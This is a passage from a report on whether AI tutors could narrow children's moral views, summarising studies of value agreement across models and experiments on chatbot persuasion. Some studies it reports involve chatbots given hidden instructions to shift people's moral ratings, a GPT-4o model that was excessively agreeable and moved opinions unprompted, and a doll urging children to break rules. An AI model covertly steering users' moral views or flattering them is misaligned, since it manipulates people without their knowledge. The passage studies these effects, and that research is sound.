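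Open-weight models could increase variety further. Their developers publish the learned numbers, or weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the models. Several Chinese companies release strong ones. A ministry of education that doesn't want its pupils to depend on a company in California could download such a model, run it on its own machines and train it on examples that reflect local views. Post-training has a large effect on the values a model expresses, so this might produce a tutor with recognisably different moral views.

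It might also produce very little difference. Retraining takes money and skilled people, and a small country may only translate the interface and add a list of forbidden topics. If twenty ministries did that with the same Chinese model, the values in all twenty national tutors would come from roughly one source. How much variety separate providers would add also depends on whether their models give different moral answers.

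## Whether different models teach the same morality

Models from different companies agree on most of the moral questions researchers have asked them. They disagree on a minority of harder questions, which each company's models tend to answer in recognisable ways. If Anna asks ChatGPT about her promise and Ben asks Gemini, they will probably get similar advice, though they might get different advice on a harder dilemma.

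Some researchers have reported near-uniformity among models, while others have reported tens of thousands of disagreements. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in which questions they chose and what they averaged.

### Where models agree

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 American and Chinese models from 10 families. Each model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks in simulated software instead of just answering questions. Every task set two values against each other without naming either. An agent managing a club's records, for instance, might have to choose between protecting the user's friend and applying the rules to everyone. Psychologists checked two sample solutions for each task, one favouring each value. Another language model checked the agent's actions against a list of behaviours and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each behaviour.

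The researchers averaged these points for each value to get a model's *adherence* to that value. They also ranked the values by which of the two scored higher in each task, much as chess ratings rank players from the results of their games.

One set of values came from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop and which explains moral judgement by a few basic concerns, here care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The 14 models' average adherence across these five values fell between 5.94 and 6.27, while scores for single values ran from about 2 to above 8. Care or loyalty scored highest for 11 of the 14 models, compared with the five or six expected if the order were random. Two Claude models and two Chinese models had the same order for all five values.

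The narrow band of averages is weaker evidence than it looks, as two of the models show.

| | Authority | Purity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.09 | 8.40 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.80 | 3.27 | 5.5 |

These two models have nearly the same average, although their priorities are almost opposite. The rankings are better evidence of similarity, but they also allow for large exceptions.

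Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme similarity in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values, such as security or tradition. They calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values. For every pair of models, the correlation between these frequencies was 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 American adults who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

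This contrast is partly an effect of the method. Each person answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 several times. With so few answers spread over ten values, chance alone would make people's profiles look different. A profile also records only totals, so two models could choose differently on many questions and still have the same profile.

Even so, the result weakens the idea that children in China and the United States will learn different morals because they use different models. Chinese rules about socialist values do not seem to have produced different advice about marriages and jobs. But the questions came from an English-language website and may miss the subjects on which the two countries' models differ most.

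Older models were less uniform. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models from 2023 and 2024 a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. The questionnaire measures willingness to harm some people for the greater good and support for impartial beneficence, the idea that people should help others regardless of how close they are to them. Most models rejected such harm more firmly than people do and endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly.

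A rough comparison using their table of results suggests that the models varied much less than the people surveyed in their views about harm, but nearly as much in their views about helping strangers (beneficence). On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation of scores on harm was about 0.7 for the models and 1.2 for the people. On beneficence, it was about 1.0 for the models and 1.2 for the people. These figures leave out models whose answers were too inconsistent to average.

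Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give similar replies on much more than moral questions. They sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how alike the replies were. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, a model from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

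Much of that similarity may come from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a reply comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief typically have a similarity of about 0.7. When they compared the original pairs with pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, a smaller effect remained, with the original pairs two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8. Nobody knows how similar people's replies would be, because neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect people's replies, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

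### Where models differ

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement among models. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In many versions, the user strongly favored one of the values. In one, the user wanted an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters.

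Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve replies. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

Most of the twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, which is less than a quarter of a collection designed to produce disagreement. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, but twelve models make 66 pairs, so it is easy to find one that disagrees.

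For many values, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. Models also varied on business effectiveness and social equity, but without a clear pattern by company. Ten of the twelve models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so many of the disagreements must have been between models from the same company.

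In one request, a student with a programming assignment due the next day asked for just the code. Three Claude models, unlike the other nine models, offered to work through the problem with the student instead. A child who often gets that reply may learn a different lesson about homework than one who gets the finished code.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the acts in 116 short scenes were. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. Models from the same company tended to cluster. Most models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the average American did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The larger and newer models were generally further from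 the American average. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, also used moral foundations theory to compare six models and found that their profiles were mostly stable across models.

Loyalty scores low in Kirgis's study and high in Dong and colleagues' *Agent-ValueBench*, but the two studies used different models and different tests. Kirgis asked models to judge a stranger, such as an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. *Agent-ValueBench* gave models tasks to do for a user, and an agent that follows its user's interests may look loyal for that reason alone. A child's AI tutor does some of both, since it comments on other people's behaviour and works for the child.

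### How both findings can be true

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports on five models from American and Chinese companies, all released by April 2026, that gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to what chance would produce.

Madur sorted the scenarios after seeing the answers, so the number of scenarios in each group is more informative than the perfect agreement in one and the poor agreement in the other. The average level of agreement on the disputed scenarios implies that one model disagreed with the other four in about fifteen cases, and that the models split three to two in only about six. At least four of the five models therefore gave the same verdict on roughly 94 of the 100 scenarios, and two models picked at random would agree about 90 percent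 of the time.

The overall figure depends on the mix of questions. Models will agree if a researcher asks mostly about cruelty and theft, but not if the researcher collects the hardest dilemmas, as Zhang and colleagues did on a much larger scale. Madur wrote the 100 scenarios alone, and nobody has counted how often children ask disputed questions. If most of their questions are easy, the models will mostly agree on them, but so do people. The narrowing that matters for this report would have to come from questions on which families differ.

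The models agreed slightly more often on the disputed scenarios when they reasoned before answering. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, though there is too little evidence to be sure of the effect. If the effect is real, AI tutors that reason at length would agree more on the questions where they now differ most.

A single model's answers also vary with how a question is presented. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models changed their verdict in 24.3 percent of cases when the same story was told from a different point of view, and in 7.5 percent after superficial edits. Anna might get a different answer if she described the Saturday from her grandmother's point of view. This adds some variety, but it depends more on how a child tells a story than on what the child's family believes.

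The software around a model also affects its moral priorities. Dong and colleagues ran three of their models in different agent programs. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked authority second instead of last. The shifts were often as large as the differences between model families. Tutors built on the same model may therefore differ morally even if their makers don't intend it.

### How models compare with people

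Models could agree with one another most of the time and still be no more alike than people are. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that when leading models labelled moral cases, two models gave the same label 91.2 percent of the time on average, while human annotators agreed 88.1 percent of the time. The difference in verdicts is small, but the reasons that models and people selected for their verdicts differed more.

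*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines dilemmas on which people disagree. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements by other users. They used a language model to reword the dilemmas so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked each model about a dilemma once for every human judgement of it, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people.

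The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly all the people agreed. But when people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the people's share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

A test that checks only whether a model's answer matches the majority's would miss the loss of minority views. Suppose 55 of 100 people think it was acceptable for Ben to break his promise. A model that answers "acceptable" every time would pass the test, but nobody who asks it would get the answer that the other 45 people gave.

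Russo and colleagues also tested a panel that drew its answers from all ten models in their study, from six families. Across all the dilemmas, the panel's average error was 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for OpenAI's models. The panel should have done much better if several companies' models had supplied the missing views, so using several providers here added only a little to using one.

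The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups, such as honesty, care and autonomy. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. Nine values were on both lists, but the models relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's.

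A second measure, normalised entropy, shows the same pattern. It is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when mentions are spread evenly over all the values. People averaged 0.57 per dilemma and models 0.46, and the gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people.

Reddit users don't represent people in general, and a more varied group would probably make the models look narrower still. The models in this study are also at least a generation old. But the study is the most relevant comparison here because it covers questions on which people differ. Its results are also consistent with Huang and colleagues' less obvious finding that the ten models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average of their human participants. A tutor that resembles the average person could therefore narrow a cohort's views without shifting their average.

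### Why models end up alike

One likely reason different models express similar moral views is that companies pre-train them on overlapping collections of public writing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models from four families, each before and after post-training. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity during short moral scenarios and found a distinct pattern for each moral foundation. They then tested these patterns on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

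The models, which included Llama from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen from China, separated moral foundations such as loyalty and fairness much as people do. They did so before post-training, which then changed only some parts of the structure. Shared training text is therefore a plausible source of their shared moral concepts. It doesn't explain shared priorities, because a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without ranking either one higher.

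The text also over-represents some societies. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in models' output, cites several studies in which models' default values resembled those of the United States and Protestant European countries. It attributes this partly to skewed training data and unequal internet use around the world. A Saudi child and a Canadian child who use the same chatbot may therefore both get answers closer to the Canadian family's views.

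Training methods can add to the similarity. Developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply, to decide which replies to reinforce. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many replies and found that reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the replies were about equally good. If two replies are equally popular but the reward model scores one higher, training will make the other rarer. When several companies hire similar raters and use similar methods, they may end up favouring the same replies. However, the study tested judgements of quality, so it is only a guess that the same happens to moral views.

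Liu and colleagues' distillation experiment showed that models also inherit leanings from other models. Jiang and colleagues say that model-written text in training data may be one reason for the overlaps they found, but outsiders cannot check because companies keep the details of their training data secret.

The documents AI companies publish about their models' values might have a similar effect. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude. Competitors can borrow from both, and both can end up in later models' training data. Nobody seems to have measured how much this happens.

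Such documents do not make models uniform, even within a company. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. On requests where the five gave very different answers, the judges found fault with all five replies 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where the answers were similar. Some of these problems came from principles that conflict or are open to interpretation. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. More precise documents may make the models that follow them more alike.

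### Whether a model can give different answers on request

Developers could also preserve variety by making a single model express different moral views. Russo and colleagues draw on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. The promise question shows how they differ.

| Kind | What the model does | What Anna and Ben get |
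|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out several reasonable views in one reply | Both read the case for keeping the promise and the case for helping the friend |
| Steerable | Adopts a view that someone has chosen | Anna's tutor treats promises as binding, and Ben's puts friends first |
| Distributional | Matches a population's range of views over many replies | If 60 percent of people would keep the promise, so do 60 percent of the replies |

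Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. It gives children more views to consider, but they all get the same list. Anna and Ben might keep their different verdicts but start to reason in the same way.

Distributional pluralism would do more to keep a cohort's views varied. But each child would hear a view picked at random, so Anna and Ben might each hear the view of the other's parents. Only steerable pluralism would preserve the link between a family's views and what its child hears.

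Russo and colleagues tested a method aimed at the distributional kind. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, favouring those that people often mention on the topic, and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. One answer about Anna's promise might rest on honesty and respect, and the next on care and harmony. The diversity of values rose by 13.1 percent, from 0.46 to 0.52 on the entropy measure, which closed about half the gap with people. The average error in the share of "acceptable" verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8. The researchers took the values from the same human judgements they used to assess the results, so the method might work less well on new dilemmas.

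To test steering, Dong and colleagues gave three models a new order for the five moral foundations, as different as possible from each model's usual order, and counted how many ended up in the right place. With an instruction in the prompt, the average was 1.3, compared with 1 for a random shuffle. With a "skill", a package of instructions built into the agent's software, the average was 3.7, although this figure uses whichever program worked best for each model. In one case GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole order.

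If tutors respond in the same way, a parent who types "teach my daughter that promises are sacred" may change what the tutor teaches less than the parent expects. Steering a tutor reliably would take more technical work, which a company or a ministry could do more easily than a family.

It is also easier to get models to vary their wording than their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors and tried five changes to the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The replies became much more varied by the study's main measures, and the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount. An AI tutor could similarly teach children the same moral view in many different wordings.

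### Who would choose the setting for a child

The experiments don't address who would decide which morality a child's tutor expresses. If parents choose, the tutor could help preserve moral differences between families. It could also shield a child from every other view, which an aunt or a schoolteacher would be less likely to do. If most parents kept the default settings, steering would do little to keep the generation's moral views varied.

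If a school or ministry chose one setting for all its pupils, they would be like children in the village with one schoolteacher. Minority families would have the most reason to object, because the official setting would probably reflect the majority's views. Some might respond as the German-American families did.

The provider keeps some control in either case, because it decides which settings exist and which views a tutor may not express. An older child may also have some control. A sixteen-year-old whose parents have set the tutor at home to defend their religion can ask another chatbot the same question on a phone.

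## How a chatbot changes one person's moral views

A conversation with a chatbot can change an adult's moral judgements. In two experiments the change was still measurable two weeks later, but researchers had instructed those chatbots to push people's views in a particular direction. Chatbots without such instructions had smaller effects, and in one experiment the effect had almost disappeared by the next task.

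There seems to be no published experiment on whether a chatbot built on a language model changes children's moral judgements. So the evidence about Anna and Ben has to come from studies of adults and from studies of how children respond to robots, a talking doll and other children.

### Chatbots built to argue for one kind of morality

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, researchers at Cambridge and Queensland built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from duties, such as not harming an innocent person, and the other argued from consequences, favouring whatever did the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 adults judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, in two or three exchanges on average, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time without a chatbot.

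Someone who approves of a harmful act that saves lives may care a great deal about consequences or may just not mind harm, and a simple count of verdicts would not show which. The researchers therefore used *process dissociation*, a method that compares answers to two sets of dilemmas. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act would do a lot of good, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both count against it.

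Suppose Anna could break her promise in order to take an injured friend to hospital, or to help a friend choose a phone case. People who care only about duty would object to breaking it in either case. People who care only about consequences would accept breaking it for the hospital trip but not for the phone case. People who care about neither would accept both.

The method turns each person's answers into two scores:

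concern for consequences = share of acts rejected when they do little good − share rejected when they do a lot of good

concern for duty = share of acts rejected when they do a lot of good ÷ (1 − concern for consequences)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and six of the ten that do a lot of good scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for consequences and 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.86 for duty. The division reflects an assumption that concern for consequences settles some cases by itself, so duty can only show in the rest. If a person scores 1 for consequences, no cases remain and the duty score cannot be calculated. The researchers excluded five such people across their two experiments.

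Each chatbot strengthened the concern it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. The table gives each group's average standardised score for the concern its chatbot argued for, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from duty | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Argued from consequences | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

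After two weeks, people had kept about 70 percent of the shift towards duty and about 80 percent of the shift towards consequences. The two groups' averages then differed by 0.53 standard deviations in concern for duty and 0.73 in concern for consequences (Cohen's *d*). The first figure means that the average person who had talked to the duty chatbot showed more concern for duty than roughly 70 percent of those who had talked to the other one.

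The spread of moral views within each group did not fall, even though everyone in a group had talked to the same chatbot. Among people who talked to the consequences chatbot, the spread of concern for consequences grew by about a third, probably because the chatbot changed some people's views a lot and others' hardly at all.

These effects are several times larger than those of China's new Politics textbooks, which typically moved attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But this doesn't show that an hour or so with a chatbot outweighs years of school, because the chatbot experiment tested people on the same dilemmas they had just discussed, and some may have remembered at the follow-up what they had decided. In the textbook study, students answered questions about their general views, in some cases years after they had left school. About a fifth of the people who started the chatbot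 experiment also dropped out before the end.

### Whether the change spreads to other questions

A second experiment tested whether the shift carried over to questions the chatbots had not discussed. It included 274 Americans, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the duty chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on concern for duty, and people who used the consequences chatbot scored 0.67 higher on concern for consequences. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including freedom of abortion, gun restrictions, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists.

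The researchers estimated how much of each chatbot's effect on policy views came through the change in moral concern. The duty chatbot made people more concerned with duty, which lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The largest drop, for freedom of abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The policies don't all belong to one political side, so the chatbot seems to have made people warier of new policies in general. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of duty see approving a new policy as an act they are responsible for, and keeping the old one as merely allowing things to continue.

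This estimate is weaker evidence than the shift in moral concern. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign how much each person came to care about duty. Some other trait might make people both more concerned with duty and more opposed to change.

The consequences chatbot had no such indirect effect on any of the policies. The researchers had expected this, because people who agree that consequences matter may still disagree about what the consequences will be. If tutors taught a cohort to weigh outcomes, its members could reason more alike and still vote differently on guns.

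### Five-minute conversations with a hidden aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used much shorter conversations. Their results come from 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did poor work, and in another, a father demanded that his son become a pilot like him. After rating an act, each person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

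For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower the person's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. After the other four, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

The average rating of acts that people had at first rated above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 about two weeks later. The average for acts they had at first rated below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Average ratings of the acts that people had not discussed barely changed.

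Teng and colleagues describe the effects as lasting and even growing. The immediate effect looks fairly solid, but the growth does not, because the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Part of that change may also have nothing to do with the chatbot. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day tends to give a milder one later, whatever happens in between. The researchers checked for this and found that harsh ratings of the undiscussed acts had also become milder by the follow-up.

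Another problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people may move that way anyway after five minutes of considering an act from several sides. The conversations about cats and dogs can't rule this out, because they gave people no reason to think about the act. A better comparison would have been a conversation about the same act with a chatbot that didn't push towards any particular rating.

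People can also change a rating without changing their moral outlook much. The conversations had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. If Ben became more lenient about a manager who favours relatives but still wanted the same punishment, it would be hard to say his morals had changed much.

### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

Most children's chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's morals. A study of spoken conversations comes closer to that situation. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Three groups then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, but they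 did not tell it to persuade anyone. They assigned it no position in the third group. A fourth group only recorded their own views.

People who talked to the model arguing that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view, compared with people who only recorded their views. Those who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points the other way. The model without an assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. In that group, people whose opinions differed most from the model's leaning tended to move furthest.

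A shift of 0.37 points on an 11-point scale is small, but it came from a single conversation, and nobody had chosen the direction of the shift. It was also largely independent of flattery. The model was excessively agreeable in almost every conversation, which made people enjoy talking to it more but had no detectable effect on how far their opinions moved.

The model also argued better for one side. It addressed people's reasons for disagreeing in 83 percent of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but in only 25 percent when it argued the opposite, where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training made the first position easier for the model to defend, although they accept that good arguments for the second may just be scarcer. If training is the cause, parents who set an AI tutor to defend an unusual family view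 may get weaker arguments from it than parents whose views resemble the model's.

The study covered one question on one topic and used one model, which OpenAI has since retired. It measured opinions straight after the conversation, and people may have felt some pressure to give answers that fitted what they had just heard.

In another experiment, the effect of an ordinary conversation disappeared quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help the person think, without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations supplied by the same models. Everyone also answered a questionnaire about how much various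 values mattered to them.

Talking to any of the three models shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change was in values such as achievement and power. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike, although each participant's advice kept some words and ideas from their own conversations. The comparison may understate the total influence of AI, because the people who read a fixed list instead of talking to a model also saw considerations written by AI.

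Group discussion may further protect people's verdicts from a chatbot's influence. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, 217 university students discussed how a self-driving car should choose between its passengers and pedestrians. Some groups included a GPT-5 agent posing as a student. The students' final decisions depended mainly on what they had thought at the start, not on whether the agent took part.

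However, people don't need a convincing argument to follow advice. *Justification optional* reports an experiment with 1,269 people who read ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas. They accepted the advice as readily without reasons as with them, and this was also true when they believed the advice came from a human. A tutor could therefore influence a child with a single confident sentence, and a child who adopts a judgment this way may have no reasons to offer when someone challenges it.

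### Children and robots

Children seem to give way to machines more easily than adults do. The best-known evidence is *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which repeated a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch asked each participant which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. When they did, participants went along with them about a third of the time.

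Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three small humanoid robots, which gave a wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. They tested 43 British children aged seven to nine, 22 with the robots and 21 alone. When the robots were wrong, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who were alone, and 74 percent of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each round had two wrong answers, so random mistakes would have matched only about half the time. When the robots were right, the two groups did about equally well.

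Among 60 adults, the robots had no detectable effect, but three human accomplices did. When the accomplices were present, 83 percent of the adults' mistakes matched the accomplices' answer. Adults also did not conform to four robots of the same type in an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues. The later experiment included no children with human accomplices, so its results can't establish whether children trust robots more or less than they trust other children.

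Later research supports the age difference, with exceptions. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many experiments but not all. The study also tested 22 secondary-school students, who fall between those ages. Each student worked on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution, even though the student had already produced evidence for the right one. Three accepted the robot's solution at once, eleven gave in after a debate and eight held out. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have given in to a classmate.

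### A talking doll's opinion on hitting

The closest test of a chatbot's moral influence on children used a doll. Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, asked 40 children aged four to ten whether various acts were OK. Two were moral wrongs, hitting and teasing another child, and three broke only social rules, such as standing up during story time. The children then played noughts and crosses with a partner and answered the questions again. Twelve had a talking doll called Cayla as their partner, 14 had an adult, and 14 had no outside influence. The partners always said the act was OK. A researcher controlled the doll from a phone, though it seemed to speak for itself.

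Children who heard Cayla changed their answers on the moral questions more often than children without a partner (p = 0.033). On the questions about social rules, the difference was not statistically significant. The adult had a clear effect on social rules but not on the moral questions, which is the more usual pattern. In a study by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016), 132 preschoolers watched two other children approve of bad behaviour. The preschoolers conformed on moral questions, but they conformed more on social rules.

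The Cayla doll's effect on children's moral answers would be worrying if it were reliable, but the evidence comes from twelve children and two questions. Some of the children may also have been testing the doll to see what it would do. When it approved of teasing, one child stared at it and answered "Not OK", then agreed with it on the next three questions.

The doll Cayla had little success in getting children to misbehave. A researcher told each child not to look inside a box, then left the child with a partner, either Cayla or an adult, who urged them to open it. Eight of 31 children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. One boy told the doll that it was "being very naughty" and moved the box away. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children treated Cayla as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. Children are unlikely to treat a chatbot that writes fluent essays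 this way, so they might defer to it more.

### Whether children believe what they repeat

A child who repeats a tutor's answer may not believe it. *Conformity to peer pressure in preschool children* (Haun and Tomasello, 2011) found that four-year-olds often agreed aloud with three other children who were obviously wrong. A follow-up showed that they had changed only what they said in public, not what they thought. Robots in a classroom may produce the same kind of agreement. A child alone with a chatbot has less reason to pretend, so the child may disagree more often, but any agreement is more likely to be sincere.

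Children also conform less as they get older. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites research in which 85 percent of children aged three to five went along with three classmates, compared with 42 percent of those aged six to eight. The study itself found that conformity can last at least a day, which suggests that some of it is more than politeness, though a day is much shorter than the two weeks in the adult experiments.

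Whether children believe what they are told about other people matters more for moral learning. According to *The impact of positive and negative testimony on children’s attitudes toward others*, what children hear about a person begins to influence their attitudes at about age seven, and negative remarks influence them more than positive ones. The experiment used puppets and only a few kinds of behaviour, but a nine-year-old who complains to a chatbot about a friend might be more affected if it calls the friend selfish than if it calls them kind.

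### From one conversation to a childhood

A child's typical conversation with a chatbot probably has less effect than the headline numbers from these experiments. The largest effects came from chatbots built to argue for one side of a dilemma, and researchers then tested people on the same dilemma. An ordinary AI tutor would more often explain the arguments on each side and let the child decide, and the child would later face different questions. The small or short-lived effects of chatbots that weren't told to take a side are therefore a better starting point for an estimate than the figures of 0.53 and 0.73.

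The estimate should be lower still because every participant in the moral experiments talked about morality or values, whereas children use chatbots largely for information and schoolwork. Only about one in eight American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from chatbots. The geometry experiment is one reason for caution, since a child who has learned to defer to a tutor on mathematics might also defer on other subjects, though nobody has tested this.

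Family and friends probably reduce the effect too. The experiments included no organised opposition to the chatbot between measurements, whereas Anna's parents can argue against its views at dinner for years. In the doll experiment, the adult changed more of the children's answers overall than Cayla did. This protection is weaker for children who don't tell their parents what they ask the chatbot. It disappears where parents share the chatbot's view, though the chatbot then has little to change.

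A chatbot's influence is probably stronger on children than on the adults in these experiments, at least on what children say. The adults had had decades to form their views, and children under ten give in to robots that adults resist. It is less certain that early influence lasts, since it may fade, as much of the family's influence does.

Repetition could raise the estimate most, and it is the hardest factor to judge. The adult experiments on moral views used a single session, while a child may talk to chatbots on most days for ten years. The effects can't simply add up. If every conversation moved people by 0.37 points, as GPT-4o did without an assigned position, 28 conversations would move them more than ten points, which exceeds the full length of the feminism scale. Later conversations must move people less, because the arguments become familiar and the remaining distance to the model's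 view shrinks. Regular reminders might still sustain a small effect that would otherwise fade within the hour.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some talked about personal matters, and others about impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The paper examines how these conversations changed people's preference for emotional support from AI. No comparable trial seems to have measured moral views, in adults or in children.

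## When influence on individuals narrows a whole generation

Chatbots can change people's moral views without making those views more alike. The chatbot that argued from consequences greatly shifted its group's average view, yet views within the group became more varied. A shared tutor could do the same to a cohort, or it could make the cohort's views more alike. Much depends on whose influence the tutor replaces and on whether it gives every child the same answer.

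### A simple model of a cohort

Some arithmetic helps here. It is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Suppose that a child's view on some moral question is a weighted average:

child's view = (1 − w) × the view the child would otherwise hold + w × the tutor's view

The weight w is the tutor's share of the influence on the child, from 0 (the child ignores the tutor) to 1 (the child copies it). Most examples below use w = 0.2. Views are in units where the cohort's spread without a tutor is 1.

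If every child hears the same view from a tutor, the tutor's part of the average adds nothing to the differences between them. Each child keeps 0.8 of their original distance from every other child, so the spread falls from 1 to 0.80. The spread would be the same whether the tutor was strict or lenient, though the cohort's average view would differ.

Having several tutors that disagree helps surprisingly little. Suppose that the tutors' views have a spread of 0.5 and that children end up with one or another regardless of what their families think. Unrelated sources of variation combine through their squares:

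spread = √((0.8 × 1)² + (0.2 × 0.5)²) = √0.65 ≈ 0.81

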